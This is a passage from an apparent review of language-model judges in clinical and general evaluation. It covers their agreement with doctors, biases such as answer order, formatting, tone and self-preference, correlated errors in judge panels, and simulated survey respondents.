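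| Criterion | Judges and specialist | Judges and resident | Specialist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

On accuracy and empathy, the judges agreed with each doctor more closely than the doctors agreed with each other. The specialist wrote the reference answers that the judges used, which may have raised the agreement on accuracy. But the resident, who had not written them, also agreed more with the judges than with the specialist. On completeness, the judges agreed with the doctors less closely than the doctors agreed with each other, and they gave higher marks than the specialist did.

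Psychotherapy seems to be harder to judge. In another study that Genovese and colleagues describe, four models rated the working alliance in 859 text-based counselling sessions, meaning the extent to which counsellor and client agree on goals, cooperate on the tasks of therapy and form a bond. The best judge was GPT-4 with detailed scoring guidelines and an instruction to extract evidence first. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.50 with those of human experts, so they account for only a quarter of the variation in the experts' ratings. Correlation also ignores leniency, so a judge that scored every session a point too high would get the same correlation. The sessions came from only nine counsellors and 82 clients, so the sample is less varied than the number of sessions suggests, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

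### Scoring, comparing and finding errors

The audit by Pakull and colleagues, published in November 2026, tested whether a judge that does well in one format also does well in others. It used six models that a hospital can run on its own computers and four sets of German clinical texts that clinicians had already rated. The judges scored summaries from 1 to 5, looked for errors in letters to cancer patients, and chose the better of two discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model. The agreement figures below use Gwet's coefficient, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but is less distorted when one verdict is rare. The ranges cover different models and instructions.

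| Task | Texts | Among clinicians | Judges and clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring report summaries | 105 summaries | 0.96 | 0.62–0.87 |
| Scoring nursing summaries | 97 summaries | 0.80 | 0.69–0.86 |
| Finding errors | 710 sections of letters | 0.89 | 0.52–0.88 |
| Choosing the better text | 35 pairs | 0.78 | 0.20–0.50 |

Choosing between two texts gave by far the lowest agreement, but the audit does not show that comparing texts is inherently harder for models than scoring them. Each format used different texts, there were only 35 pairs, and every judge chose the model-written summary more often than clinicians did. Clinicians preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the judge that Pakull and colleagues examined most closely, did so in 66.3%. Zheng and colleagues tried both formats on the same MT-Bench answers. GPT-4 agreed with people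 equally often in both formats when ties were excluded, and slightly more often in direct comparison when they were included (66% against 60% for separate scores). A hospital should therefore test a judge in the format it plans to use.

The high figures for scoring can also mislead, because the coefficient counts a near miss as almost correct. On a scale from 1 to 5, a one-point error counts only a sixteenth as much as a four-point error. A judge that was off by one point on every summary would still have 94% weighted agreement before the correction for chance. This helps explain how Pakull and colleagues could find fairly high coefficients even though replacing the clinicians with gpt-oss-120b changed 57.2% of the scores. Many of the changes were in the same direction. On report summaries, the judge overrated accuracy by an average of 0.66 points and conciseness by 1.31.

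Agreement is arguably the wrong measure for judges used to find errors. The judge that caught the most errors, a version of Qwen3, found 90% of the errors that the cancer specialists had marked as major or critical. It also had the lowest agreement in that task, 0.52, because it flagged many sections that the specialists considered sound. A hospital might prefer it to a judge that agrees with doctors more often but misses more errors.

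Pakull and colleagues also report that, when scoring summaries, model judges diverged most from clinicians on items where the clinicians were unanimous. This partly reflects the measure, which compares the spread of the judge's scores with that of the clinicians' scores. If all four clinicians give a 4, any other score counts as a complete mismatch, whereas a 3 or a 5 may match one of them when they disagree. The judges' average error in points was slightly smaller on the unanimous items.

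### Explicit criteria

A common explanation for these differences is that judges agree with experts more when the criteria are explicit and checkable than when they call for interpretation. Several results fit this explanation. In one study in the review by Genovese and colleagues, Llama 2 and human reviewers looked for contradictions in 40 clinical notes. The best kappas were 1.00 for the patient's gender, 0.79 for age and 0.32 for parts of the body, where it is less obvious what counts as a contradiction. In another, five models judged 1,080 answers to medical questions. They matched the experts' label 97.6% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 48.6% on empathy. Bad answers were rare, so a judge could have scored well on scientific consensus by approving nearly everything. To check for this, the researchers added 35 deliberately wrong answers, and the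 judges caught almost all of them.

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), five models and six clinicians scored about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda, using 11 general criteria such as alignment with medical consensus. The best model judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians' average score on four of the 11 criteria. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, instead uses yes-or-no criteria that doctors wrote for each case, such as whether an answer includes the right medicine and dose. GPT-4.1, an older model, matched doctors on all 34 of the HealthBench criteria tested. The wording of the criteria may not fully explain the difference in results, because the two studies also differ in setting and material.

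The ophthalmology results fit less well. Empathy is supposed to be a matter of interpretation, but Bulla and colleagues defined the top mark as explicit emotional acknowledgement or support alongside the substantive answer, which a rater can look for in the text. Completeness was also explicitly defined, as whether the answer addressed none, some or all of the medical questions in the comment, yet agreement was poor. A likely reason is that raters still have to judge how many questions a rambling comment contains and whether a brief remark addresses one of them.

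More detailed instructions do not reliably improve agreement with experts either. In the therapy study, detailed guidelines raised the judges' correlations with experts by about 24% on average. In another study that Genovese and colleagues describe, GPT-4o's average error on a 0–3 scale fell from 1.20 to 0.94 when researchers added examples to its instructions, and to 0.62 with detailed guidelines. But when Pakull and colleagues gave their judges the definitions from the clinicians' own training material, the average scoring error rose for all six models. Sample judgements reduced the error for three models and left it roughly unchanged for the others. Pakull and colleagues suggest that written rules override the meaning a model has already learned for a word such as "thorough", though they did not test this directly.

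A narrower version of the explanation therefore seems to hold. Agreement tends to be high when a rater can answer the question by pointing to something in the text, and a longer rubric helps only if it lets the rater do this.

### Variation among clinicians

People can disagree even when they apply a fully explicit rule. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, asked eight clinicians to sort 30 written cases into three levels of cardiovascular risk. European guidelines give a formula for assessing most patients' risk, with thresholds for each age group and fixed categories for conditions such as diabetes. Three senior cardiologists set the reference answers. They initially disagreed on three of the 30 cases and settled those by discussion.

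The individual clinicians' kappas against this reference varied very widely, from 0.15 to 0.93. The kappa for all their ratings pooled was 0.52, and their agreement with one another was 0.44 on Gwet's coefficient. These figures are rough because there were only 30 cases, and the 95% interval for the pooled kappa runs from 0.28 to 0.67. None of the clinicians confused the lowest level of risk with the highest.

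The models in this study classified patients rather than judging another system's output, but the same problem arises for a judge. The best model, GPT-4o, had a kappa of 0.69, which is better than the pooled clinicians but much worse than the best clinician, so how good a model has to be to match a doctor depends on the doctor. The models extracted the facts they needed almost perfectly and made their errors mainly in applying the rule. When Ferreira Santos and colleagues had a program apply the formula to those facts, in the 20 cases where the formula was valid, kappa rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model. A judge that has to apply a formula should probably leave the arithmetic to a program too.

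In Rwanda, the average kappa was 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a clinician and a model. Agreement with the model was low, but a judge has little room to do much better when clinicians agree so little with each other. Williams and colleagues note that clinicians trained in different settings approach the same case differently, so some of this disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion that would be lost in a single reference.

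### Imitating individual raters

A model judge could also be used to reproduce one person's ratings, including the unusual ones. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, SIGDIAL 2026) tested this with 32 trained raters. They made 4,200 comparisons between pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the more helpful or less harmful reply or answering "neutral". For each rater, a model received up to eight of that person's earlier choices and predicted new ones. Some versions also included a record of the rater's clicks or a spoken explanation recorded afterwards.

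The best set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet given eight of a rater's choices with explanations, correctly predicted 58.1% of choices about harmlessness and 55.8% about helpfulness. Without any information about the rater, the same model got 48.2% and 50.0% right. Including records of clicks tended to make predictions worse. Examples from the same rater helped more than examples from another rater, so the model did learn a little about the individual. Overall, the method did not significantly beat a rule that always guesses each person's most common choice. On items where a rater disagreed with the majority, it was right about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options.

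People who often chose "neutral" were the hardest to imitate on helpfulness, where the correlation between neutral choices and accuracy was −0.89. On harmlessness it was only −0.27. People who often dissented from the group were harder to imitate on both tasks (−0.68 and −0.46). This may be because "neutral" covers several states of mind, from seeing no difference to being unable to decide, or because such raters are less consistent. Nobody in He and colleagues' study rated the same items twice, so their consistency is unknown. Either way, a panel of imitated raters would probably underrepresent the undecided and the dissenters, whom a consensus judge already overlooks.

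### Shared errors, new systems and patients' outcomes

An error that the judge and the human experts both make counts as agreement, while an error that only the judge catches counts as disagreement. In the GPT-4o study with the 0–3 scale, for example, the judge flagged that an answer about asthma included medicines that are not for asthma, which the human reviewer had missed. Agreement studies can reveal errors that a judge shares with the system it is judging, but only if the experts spot them. This matters for the surgery chatbot because it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model as its judge. The doctors' ratings revealed the 35 bad exchanges that the judge passed, but a hospital that later used the judge alone would have no such check.

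Adding a second or third model does not adequately replace that check. In the Rwandan study, models agreed with each other (average pairwise kappa 0.53) much more than with clinicians. Nearly all the models gave every answer a perfect score for the absence of demographic bias, although local clinicians, who disagreed among themselves, saw a potential for bias in some answers. Williams and colleagues' best panel of models matched the clinicians' average on five criteria instead of four, but it also failed on bias.

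The same judge may agree with experts less on one system than on another. The judge in the surgery study passed 94.6% of the exchanges that doctors considered correct and rejected 90.2% of the rest. Suppose an improved chatbot handles 98% of exchanges correctly and the judge's error rates stay the same. In 1,000 exchanges, the judge would reject 18 of the 20 bad ones and about 53 of the 980 good ones. Three-quarters of its rejections would be wrong, compared with 13% in the study, and kappa for correct versus incorrect would fall from 0.84 to about 0.38. The error rates could also change, as they did between the two models in Fiedler's comparison.

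None of these studies tracked what happened to patients. Collaco and colleagues counted an answer as good if doctors considered it accurate, relevant and safe, but a patient can misread or ignore such an answer. The ratings of therapy sessions describe the relationship between counsellor and client, not whether the client recovered. To find out whether a judge's marks predict outcomes, researchers would have to link them to later events, such as complications or emergency visits. They would have to do the same with the doctors' marks, since a doctor's rating of a chatbot's answer is only a prediction of whether it will help.

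## Experiments that isolate the errors of model judges

Agreement studies count how often a model judge disagrees with human experts, but they rarely show why. A judge that rejects a sound answer may have misread it, or it may have reacted to the answer's length, tone or position in the prompt. To separate these causes, researchers change one feature that should not affect the verdict, hold everything else fixed and count how often the verdict changes.

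### The perturbation method

Ye and colleagues (2024) collected tests for twelve such biases in a catalogue called CALM. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the tests for nine of these biases on two judges from CALM's time and five from 2026. Each item has a question and two answers, one better than the other. Some tests change the items using a fixed template, such as swapping the answers or adding a sentence that claims 90% of people prefer one of them. For other tests, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote an answer, for example to make it longer or angrier, while keeping its conclusion.

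A judge may also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt again, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract the changes that repetition alone produces. GPT-4o changed 26% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places and 5% when the prompt was repeated, so order accounts for about 21 verdicts in 100. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a 2026 model, the figures were 15% and 9%, a difference of 6. The table shows this difference for each change tested, in verdicts per 100.

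| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the answers | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Claiming that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Crediting the worse answer to a famous model | 10 | 6 | 1–6 |
| Padding the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Padding the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Rewriting either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
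| Adding an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Adding an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |

The order of answers, claimed majorities and famous names now have little effect on verdicts. Emotional tone and invented citations still change many of them, and padding has started to count against an answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which also tested twelve biases, found that strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several.

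These figures depend on the assumption that the change should not matter. That assumption is safe for the templates, which do not change the answers' wording, but a rewrite can alter an answer's quality along with its tone. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had people check similar rewrites and found no measurable difference in perceived quality. Lukassen and colleagues relied on CALM's own checks, so their results for tone and padding are less certain than those for order.

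### Answer order

Suppose a judge compares chatbots A and B on 100 questions, once with A's answer first and once with B's first. It prefers A in both orders on 30 questions and B in both orders on another 30. On the remaining 40, it picks whichever answer comes first. A then wins 70 to 30 when its answers come first and loses 30 to 70 when they come second. The average is a tie, the same result a perfectly consistent judge would give if the chatbots were equally good. Averaging removes the advantage of going first, but it also hides that 40% of the comparisons gave no evidence about which answer was better.

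Counting how often the first answer wins can also hide the problem. In this example the first answer wins 70% of the time, which looks suspicious. If the judge instead always picked the first answer on 20 of the 40 questions and the second on the other 20, the first answer would win exactly half the time, even though 40% of the verdicts would still depend on order. A study therefore needs to report the flip rate, the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the winner.

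In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judges released up to April 2026. The median judge changed its verdict after a swap 9% of the time on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. Repeating the same prompt would not have revealed the problem, because a judge that always picks the same position gives the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also had the largest overall preference for one position.

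Flip rates can be much higher when the answers are close in quality and the judge has to choose one. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates from 24% for gpt-oss-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that chose at random each time would flip on 50% of pairs.

One proposed mechanism is that language models give more weight to text near the start of a prompt. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model can favour either position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected its choice in 329 cases, and in 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of its 908 such cases.

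Reasoning before answering seems to greatly reduce position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was worst in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and nearly disappeared when models wrote a long chain of reasoning first. This may explain why Norman and colleagues, who switched built-in reasoning off, found more position bias in some 2026 models than Lukassen and colleagues, whose judges explained each verdict before giving it.

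Order effects are also returning in a new kind of judge, the typed decision model, which gives a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. A typical one costs about a thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 language-model judge. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models and found that swapping the order of the two answers changed 8% to 24% of verdicts, depending on the model. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes the advantage of either position. This doubled the cost and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points.

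For judges that give a verdict instead of a probability, the usual remedy is to show the two answers in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts differ. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this with five models from 2024 and 2025. On MT-Bench, it raised agreement with human votes by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, a test where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, it lowered accuracy for all five models, by 11 points for GPT-4o. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, so the rule loses a correct verdict whenever the judge is right in only one order. Swapping is still worth doing when comparing two chatbots, if the researcher reports how often the verdicts differed next to the score.

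### Length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues tested whether model judges prefer longer answers. They took an answer containing a list and added rephrased copies of its items, which made it longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9% of the time. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses a similar test in several languages, repeating sentences so that the longer answer is strictly worse.

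The 2026 judges in the table have the opposite tendency. Padding the better answer reversed 10% to 19% of their verdicts, even though they were instructed to ignore length. Some of these reversals are probably justified, because both answers in this test reach the right conclusion and the better one is mainly clearer, an advantage that padding may remove.

Judge models from 2024 and 2025 differed in whether they favoured padded answers. Soumik gave five judges pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. Each judge's score was the share of pairs on which it preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter. The scores included +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five judges could still recognise when extra length was useful. When Soumik cut a complete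 answer to 40% of its length, they preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

Studies that don't control the content give conflicting results on whether judges favor longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, where eight models ranked each other's answers to clinicians' questions, a doubling of answer length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. The same paper describes an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers kept high scores even when they were paired with unrelated questions. Longer medical answers may be more complete, but that cannot explain the result with unrelated questions.

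Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. The judges compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people also judged 30 of the pairs, to check whether formatting made the answers easier to read. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, although two raters are very few.

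Asking for step-by-step analysis only partly reduced the preference, to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A simpler remedy is to strip the formatting from all answers before judging them, unless formatting is part of what the study measures, as it might be for discharge instructions.

### Tone and authority

Emotional tone is the clearest example of an effect that has not shrunk. In the sentiment test, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing their conclusions. One angry answer to an arithmetic question about the price of two cars opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Such rewrites changed 29% to 38% of verdicts among the 2026 judges. Among the typed decision models, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had the emotional tone.

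How much of this is bias is debatable. A judge rating helpfulness has some reason to mark down a rude answer, and a person might do the same. The specific rewrite also mattered far more than the judge, accounting for 90% of the variation in which verdicts the language-model judges changed. Some rewrites may be worse answers, and only human ratings of the same pairs could show which ones.

CALM reported that judges trusted an answer more when it cited a source, even an invented one. Newer judges seem to trust cited answers less, since adding a citation to the better answer changes 26 to 35 of every 100 verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues measured the direction of this effect precisely for the typed decision models. A typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. But one of the invented sources credits Nelson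 Mandela with a remark about a bird leaving its nest. Judges could reasonably distrust that citation, and nobody has yet repeated the test with real ones.

Researchers need to add a suspicious citation to better answers as well as worse ones. If they add it only to the worse answers, a judge that penalises all citations will look accurate.

### Preference for a model's own text

Several studies have found that judges favour text from the model they run on. This is hard to establish, because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* deals with this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight unlabelled answers. The measure is:

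self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Since first place is rank 1, a positive number means that the model placed its own answers higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7, a difference of almost three places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven.

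Counting wins would have been a misleading way to measure self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the other judges also rated them highest, so its self-preference was only 0.97 places. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers above just 18.8% of the competition, but it still favored them, since the other judges ranked them even lower.

Self-preference can change a ranking even when the verdicts of eight judges are averaged. With all eight included, GPT-5.6 Sol came out slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, at 4.30 against 4.39 (lower is better). Leaving out each model's verdict on itself changes Sol's average to about 4.67 and Sonnet's to about 4.47, which puts Sonnet ahead.

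Self-preference has at least two possible explanations. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and favoured them, which suggests that recognition drives the preference. Wataoka and colleagues instead linked it to familiarity, since judges gave higher marks than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a model can easily predict. The medical study fits familiarity better, because telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A model may also apply the same standard when writing and when judging. That would be a difference in standards more than favouritism, but it would distort a comparison in the same way.

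The preference can extend to related models. In the same study, judges ranked answers from their own developer's two models 1.27 places higher than other judges did, though that figure includes each judge's own answers. Li and colleagues (2025) describe "preference leakage", in which a judge favours a model that was trained on text written by the judge or a closely related model. Developers often train models on text from other models, so models with different names may still be related.

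*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), however, reports that models prefer model-written text to human text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Genovese and colleagues describe a result consistent with this shared preference, in which a GPT-4 judge scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even when people preferred the human ones. If models do share this preference, a comparison between a doctor's text and a chatbot's would be unfair even with a judge from a different developer.

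Hiding the authors' names does not solve the problem, and neither does changing the rubric. Self-preference was 1.26 places without any criteria, and in other research by Pombal and colleagues it persisted even with yes-or-no criteria. In scored conversations with a simulated patient, average self-preference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, but still large enough to separate closely matched systems. The most direct remedy is to exclude a judge's verdicts on its own model and on others from the same developer.

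### Bunched scores and the wording of the rubric

Judges that give scores often use only part of the scale. In the medical study, the lowest-ranked model, with an average rank of 7.0 out of eight, still received an average of 16.4 points out of 25, while the highest-ranked, with an average rank of 1.9, received 23.1. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that received 1, 7 and 8 points from three human examiners and 5.5, 5.5 and 6 from three model judges. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that the essay omitted the decisive section of the law. At least two of the models noticed the same omission but still placed the essay at the level the rubric describes as a correct answer with acceptable reasoning. A rubric's general descriptions can therefore narrow the range of scores even when the judge has noticed what is wrong.

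Bunching is different from leniency, and judges are not always lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, a judge given the official answers failed 10.8% of all responses that people accepted and passed only 0.9% that people rejected. It often failed answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific.

Ranking the answers avoids bunched scores, but it cannot show whether the best answer is good enough. Another option is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. A judge that gives a 60% probability to a score of 3 and 40% to a score of 4 then reports 3.4 instead of 3. The G-Eval method, which Genovese and colleagues describe, does this and captures smaller differences between texts. The average will still be too high if the judge gives too much probability to high scores.

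The wording of the instructions mainly affects close calls. When the judges in the medical study were asked only for overall quality, without the five criteria, they ordered 91.5% of pairs the same way as with the criteria and chose the same best answer 87.1% of the time, but their full ranking of eight answers stayed the same in only 16.1% of cases. For the typed decision models, rearranging the same text in the request changed about 5% of verdicts.

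Itemised rubrics, a common remedy, had little effect on their own in Soumik's experiments. Scoring five criteria before giving a verdict changed judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. Combining the rubric with step-by-step analysis and an order swap raised agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly changed it for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On LLMBar, the same combination reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, while step-by-step analysis alone raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. Remedies therefore need to be tested again for each new judge and task.

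### Questions the judge cannot answer

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 misjudged answers to mathematics questions that it could often solve when asked directly. It graded 14 of 20 cases wrongly, apparently because it was misled by the answers it was shown. When it solved each problem first and then judged the answers against its own solution, it graded 3 of 20 wrongly.

That remedy depends on the judge solving the problem correctly. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues collected human verdicts on whether models' answers were correct and found that judges graded poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. They recommend giving the judge a reference answer written by a person. Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. If a judge can answer 90 of 100 questions, grades responses to those with 95% accuracy, and guesses at random on the other ten, its overall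 accuracy is still 90.5%.

The problem has shrunk on older tests as models have improved. On JudgeBench, judges' agreement with the correct verdicts (kappa) was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, all three had kappas between 0.45 and 0.49. A judge's agreement with human preferences is therefore a poor guide to whether it can check facts. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench.

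Reference answers are most useful on new and difficult questions, where they also take the most effort to write. They can introduce errors when a question has several good answers, because a judge may mark down a response for differing from the reference, as happened in the legal study. A list of the facts that any acceptable answer must contain would probably be safer than a single reference answer.

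### Panels of judges

Combining several judges from different developers might cancel out any biases the individual judges have. Genovese and colleagues describe an early test by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did on a set of trivia questions, with a kappa of 0.906 against 0.841. The panel was also cheaper.

A majority vote reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on 10.4% of answers (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If they are all wrong on the same 20%, the majority will also be wrong on 20%, and every one of those wrong votes will be unanimous. Adding more judges that make the same mistakes would not lower the error rate.

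Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is approximately:

effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × c]

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

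All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, about the same as the 71.8% of its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Established methods of combining votes, such as weighting them by each judge's accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. People also disagree on many of these items, so some of the errors are minority opinions. But shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap on the main dataset, and the panel was worth only 2.0 independent judges when it chose between pairs of chatbot answers.

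*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure, with ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

These results are consistent with the earlier success of panels. A panel usually beats its average member, but it may not beat its best one, which researchers often cannot identify without human labels. Panels help much more against biases that differ between judges, such as each model's preference for its own text, than against biases the judges share, such as a preference for Markdown or model-written prose. Reporting a panel's agreement as if every vote were independent makes the result look far more certain than it is.

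### Human audits

To catch errors that all the judges share, people should check a random sample of the items on which the judges agree, as well as items on which they disagree. In Kohli's main experiment, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Checking only the disagreements would have saved money but missed all 29 errors.

Auditors should also mark an item before they see the judge's verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who only correct a model's output can start approving it without checking it properly. Some of the MT-Bench raters who were willing to change their choice after seeing GPT-4's judgement may have noticed a real mistake, but an audit that allows such changes is no longer an independent check on the judge.

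A random audit also provides the data needed to correct the judge's scores statistically, but Dorner and colleagues showed that this saves few human labels when the judge is no better than the system it judges. Audits are still needed after a judge has passed every known test, because someone can write text designed to get higher scores than it deserves.

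## Surveys and experiments rerun with simulated participants

Researchers test simulated participants by putting the questions from a completed human study to a model and comparing the two sets of results. They cannot mark a single simulated reply right or wrong, because a survey question about trust in banks, for example, has no correct answer. They can compare the average answer, the spread of answers, the differences between groups and, in an experiment, the treatment effect, which is how much an intervention changes people's answers or behaviour. A simulated sample may match people on one of these measures but not on the others.

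### The loss of variation

Suppose 100 people rate their trust in banks from 1 to 5, and 20 of them choose each number. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.41. In a simulated sample of 100, 10 choose 2, 80 choose 3 and 10 choose 4. The average is still 3, but the standard deviation is only 0.45 and the variance is 90% lower. The simulation misses the fifth of real people who gave the lowest rating.

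The missing variation also distorts experiments. Suppose an advertisement raises trust by 0.3 points in both samples. To compare experiments, researchers usually divide the effect by the standard deviation, which gives 0.21 for the people and 0.67 for the simulated sample. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16 divided by the square of this standardized effect in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A researcher who planned the study from a simulated pilot would recruit 36 people per group but would need about 356.

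Differences between groups also look more important among simulated participants. If supporters of two equally large parties average 2.9 and 3.1 in both samples, party explains 0.5% of the variance among the people and 5% among the simulated participants.

Several studies have found this loss of variation. Madden describes experiments by Aher and colleagues in which models' answers clustered too tightly and were consistently closer to the correct answer than people's. Simulated participants like these would be useless for studying how people misjudge facts.

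### Opinion surveys

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 existing datasets into one test of how well models predict a group's answers. The participants came from more than 130 countries, and the questions include opinion polls, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and gambles. Hu and colleagues presented the test at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. For each question, a chat model reads a description of the group and states what percentage of it chose each option. The score compares the model with a guess that splits the answers equally:

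score = 100 × (1 − distance between model and people / distance between equal split and people)

The distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If people split 70 to 30 and the model predicts 60 to 40, its distance is 10 points, the equal split's is 20, and the score is 50. A model that predicts 90 to 10 scores 0, even though it picked the right majority. (The benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise fail on questions where people split evenly.)

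The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, which is worse than the equal split. All of these models are now old, and scores rose with model size, so newer models may do better. Giving models more time to reason made almost no difference.

The models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes, and worse on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. Even the best models often did worse than an equal split across the answer options on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, and on ratings of jokes. Their scores fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points when they had to predict the answers of a particular group instead of the general population. The fall was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.9 points) and smallest for men and women (1.2 points). Hu and colleagues chose questions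 on which groups differ a lot, so the fall would probably be smaller on typical questions.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a baseline that is harder to beat than an equal split. This baseline was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The models predicted individual people's answers from details such as age, education and politics. Ten of the questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 came from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries.

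On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time and the best model did no better. A simple statistical model fitted to the same demographics reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the best model 27.7%. The comparison somewhat favors the table, which contains other people's answers to the same question. A researcher with a new question has no such table. Still, the results show that language models don't improve accuracy where those answers exist.

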